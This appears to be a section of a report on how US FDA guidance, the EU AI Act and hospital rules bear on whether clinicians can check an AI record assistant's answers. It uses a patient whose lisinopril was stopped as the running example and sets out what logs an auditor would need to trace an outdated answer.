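US law gives developers a reason to provide the sources behind an answer, even though hospitals can't make clinicians open them. Software that supports medical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, the AI Act will require human oversight of many medical AI systems from August 2028. Neither law specifically requires a system to show how a fact in a patient's record has changed.

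### The US exemption

Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device in the United States, which puts it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

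1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment (the recommendation criterion).
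4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them (the review criterion).

A developer can still sell software that fails the review criterion, but must treat it as a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients is not exempt from device status, even if it shows its sources well.

### What a clinician should be able to review

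FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways. Most of what the guidance recommends under the review criterion is product information that is the same for every patient: the product's intended use, the data it needs, and how the developer built and tested it.

FDA recommends that each output include relevant patient-specific information and "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, explains how the patient's data match the guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, software uses the number of steps a lung patient walks each day, shows the date of the measurement, and warns about days without data.

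By contrast, FDA would regulate a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not adequately disclose what it takes from the record or which variables influenced its suggestions. The agency also warns against information overload. It favors putting the most important information first and making more detail available, as in the earlier lisinopril display.

The guidance does not discuss entries that later notes reversed. Its closest passage says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". The August note that stopped lisinopril is surely material to a recommendation about the patient's blood pressure, but FDA doesn't explain how thoroughly software must search for such a note. A duty to look for later changes is therefore an interpretation of the guidance.

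FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the review criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Citing a 2004 conference paper, the agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. More time alone may not solve the problem, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

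### What changed from 2022

The previous guidance, from 2022, considered urgency and automation under the recommendation criterion, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency now counts under the review criterion instead. The law firm Covington considers the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged, and notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA still hasn't settled which decisions are time-critical. As a rough guide, software that predicts cardiovascular events over the next 24 hours is a device in FDA's examples, while a similar program without that time limit can avoid enforcement.

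A more substantial change affects software that offers only one recommendation. FDA still interprets the recommendation criterion as excluding a specific treatment instruction, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Developers had also complained about how much they had to disclose. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the 2022 demands as "virtually impossible to meet" and hard to reconcile with protecting proprietary information. The 2026 guidance calls for a summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the intended user. The 2022 version already recommended showing patient-specific information and gaps.

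### Three outputs for the same patient

Suppose that the patient who stopped lisinopril in August visits a doctor on October 1. A record assistant could produce any of the following outputs:

| Output | What the guidance makes clear | What is open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "August 18: Dry cough. Stop ACE inhibitor." | Software that only displays record information is not decision support | Whether a model that selects the line is only displaying it |
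| "The patient's hypertension is controlled." | Software may analyze blood pressure readings from separate visits | Whether this is a summary or a specific diagnostic output |
| "Replace lisinopril with losartan." | This is a treatment recommendation, so the clinician must be able to review its basis | Whether losartan is the only clinically appropriate option |

The retrieved line is the output least likely to make the software a device. The Cures Act separately exempts software for electronic patient records, but not if it is intended to interpret or analyze those records for diagnosis or treatment. An ordinary word search probably qualifies for this exemption. A language model that chooses the August note over the May medication list has arguably interpreted the record, and FDA does not address this case. Even if the assistant counted as decision support, the doctor could read the line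 it returned, but could not confirm from that line alone that it was current.

The statement that hypertension is controlled is harder to classify. If a doctor wrote this in a note and the assistant repeats it with the date, the output is close to retrieval. If the assistant infers control from several readings, it is making an assessment. FDA lists patient data summaries among the functions that meet the recommendation criterion but excludes specific diagnostic outputs, and the statement has features of both. To satisfy the review criterion, the assistant should probably show the readings, the target range and the changes in treatment. It should also indicate if nobody has measured the patient's blood pressure since August.

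The type of readings also matters because software that analyzes a pattern fails the first criterion. FDA does not generally consider routine vital signs from separate visits to be a pattern, but it does consider hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to be one. An assistant could therefore analyze six months of clinic readings and remain exempt, but might count as a device if it drew the same conclusion from a continuous monitor. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements.

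The instruction to replace lisinopril with losartan is the most likely to make the software a device. Losartan is a reasonable choice for someone who coughs on an ACE inhibitor, but other blood-pressure drugs could also be suitable. If so, FDA's policy for cases with only one appropriate option would not apply. A list of drugs to consider would fit the recommendation criterion better, if the doctor could see the guideline, the patient's cough and which test results were missing. However, one of FDA's examples of a single appropriate option is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, and the guidance gives no criteria for deciding when only one option is appropriate.

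The same chat window could produce all three outputs. FDA can assess a product's functions separately, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of functions, and its output depends on what the user types. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the agency asked for comments on generative AI in August 2026, in a discussion paper with 26 questions. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and does not propose a change in policy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is also little precedent.

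### The European Union's AI Act

In the United States, giving clinicians a way to check software can exempt it from medical device regulation. The EU's 2024 AI Act instead requires human oversight of software it regulates as high-risk.

Under the EU AI Act, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This usually includes software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Under EU guidance, software that only stores records or performs a simple search is not a medical device. A system that produced the losartan recommendation would therefore probably be high-risk, and so would one that produced the statement about hypertension if its developer intended the statement to guide treatment. A simple search that returned the August line would not be high-risk. The Act also classes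 systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, whether or not they are medical devices.

Three articles bear on whether people can check an answer:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that developers and users can identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organizations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and how to read the logs.
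- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

A developer could comply with Article 13 partly by showing passages from the record, but the article doesn't require this. Article 14 also doesn't specify whether a doctor needs one source line or a series of dated entries to interpret an answer.

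These requirements do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026 (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, a year later than before (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for emergency triage, it is December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

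### US rules for record systems and hospitals

Another set of US rules requires developers of certified record systems to disclose "source attributes" for the decision support tools they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes such as the developer, the funding source, the intended use and a description of the training data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen or through a link. "Source" here refers to information about the tool, so these disclosures don't show a doctor which note a dose of lisinopril came from.

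The rules cover predictive tools, which Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as models that learn from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A language model's assessment of hypertension would probably qualify. The disclosure duty applies to developers of certified systems, so it probably does not cover a hospital that builds its own assistant, as Stanford did.

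In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, proposes removing these AI disclosure requirements altogether. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The plan would also drop the certification requirement for audit reports, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. It was still a proposal in August 2026.

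Accreditation adds little to what is required of individual answers. The Joint Commission, a major accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes the guidance as non-binding, with recommendations on governance, transparency, and reporting of safety events. In June 2026, the commission launched a voluntary certification based on it (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The certification assesses how a hospital governs AI and does not evaluate individual products, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A hospital could therefore earn it while using an assistant that gives answers without the notes behind them.

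### What an auditor would need

Suppose that the assistant answers "20 mg" on October 1, the doctor prescribes lisinopril again, and the cough returns. In December, an auditor opens the record and finds the August note. There are at least four possible explanations:

- A colleague did not enter the August note until October 3, so the assistant could not have found it.
- The doctor had limited the search to the past month.
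- The assistant searched the full record but missed or misread the note.
- The assistant displayed the note beside its answer and the doctor overlooked it.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the December record could look the same in every case. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to keep information from the time of the answer:

| What to keep | What the auditor can find out |
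|---|---|
| The question, the answer and the time | What the doctor asked and what the assistant replied |
| The passages shown and their locations | Whether the doctor could have seen that the drug was stopped |
| The date of each event and the date of its entry in the record | Whether an old dose had acquired a new date through copying |
| The version of the record and the part searched | Whether the August note was available to the assistant |
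| The model's version, instructions and search settings | Whether the hospital has since changed the part that failed |

Rerunning the question in December would not replace these records, because the model or the notes may have changed. To save space and protect privacy, the hospital could store links to entries instead of copying their text. This works only if the record system preserves old versions. If staff overwrite the medication list, a link will lead the auditor to the wrong text.

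The items in the table follow from the argument for showing evidence, and US law does not require them. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data. These logs can show who opened a record, but HIPAA does not explicitly require them to include the passages an assistant displayed.

Article 12 of the AI Act comes closer because it requires logs that help identify risks. A regulator could reasonably interpret that to include the question and the evidence, but the article doesn't list them for medical systems. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, it says the logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. EU lawmakers could have written a similar list for medical questions, with the version of the record in place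 of the database.

The AI Act also requires developers and the organizations using their systems to keep logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short if a clinician copies an answer into a note and someone relies on it a year later.

### Who has time to check

Giving clinicians a right to review evidence can make it easier to blame them for not reviewing it. Doctors in a busy clinic may have no more time to read a series of dated entries than doctors making decisions that FDA would consider urgent. The Boston physicians described earlier answered most questions from a summary without opening the record. If one of those answers had been outdated, the developer could have argued that the physician should have checked the listed source notes.

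The US exemption makes this objection stronger. A developer that makes its software easier to review is more likely to avoid FDA oversight, which shifts some of the work of finding errors from the regulator to the clinician. The exemption also depends on whether the developer intended to enable review, not on how often clinicians do it. FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet this criterion, but it does not set a minimum rate of checking.

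Health care providers have objected to bearing this responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The American Medical Association also wants limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, according to its *White House AI Action Plan*.

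Hiding the evidence would not relieve the doctor of responsibility, because someone still has to decide whether to prescribe lisinopril. A doctor who doubts an answer shown without evidence has to search the whole record. Lawmakers could require developers to show evidence and also hold them responsible for finding later entries that change an answer. If the assistant never displayed the August note, the stored passages would help the doctor show that they had not overlooked it on the screen.

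But the same records could count against a doctor who had the August note on the screen but no time to read it. The reply therefore works only if hospitals allow time for checking and developers limit how much doctors have to check, as the earlier lisinopril display does by saying in the answer that the drug was stopped in August.

When a hospital builds its own assistant, it is both developer and employer, which complicates the division of responsibility. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate framework for AI that academic medical centers build and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that regulators should neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Such a framework could require hospitals to keep the records in the table, which would let outside auditors check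 a hospital's account of an error.
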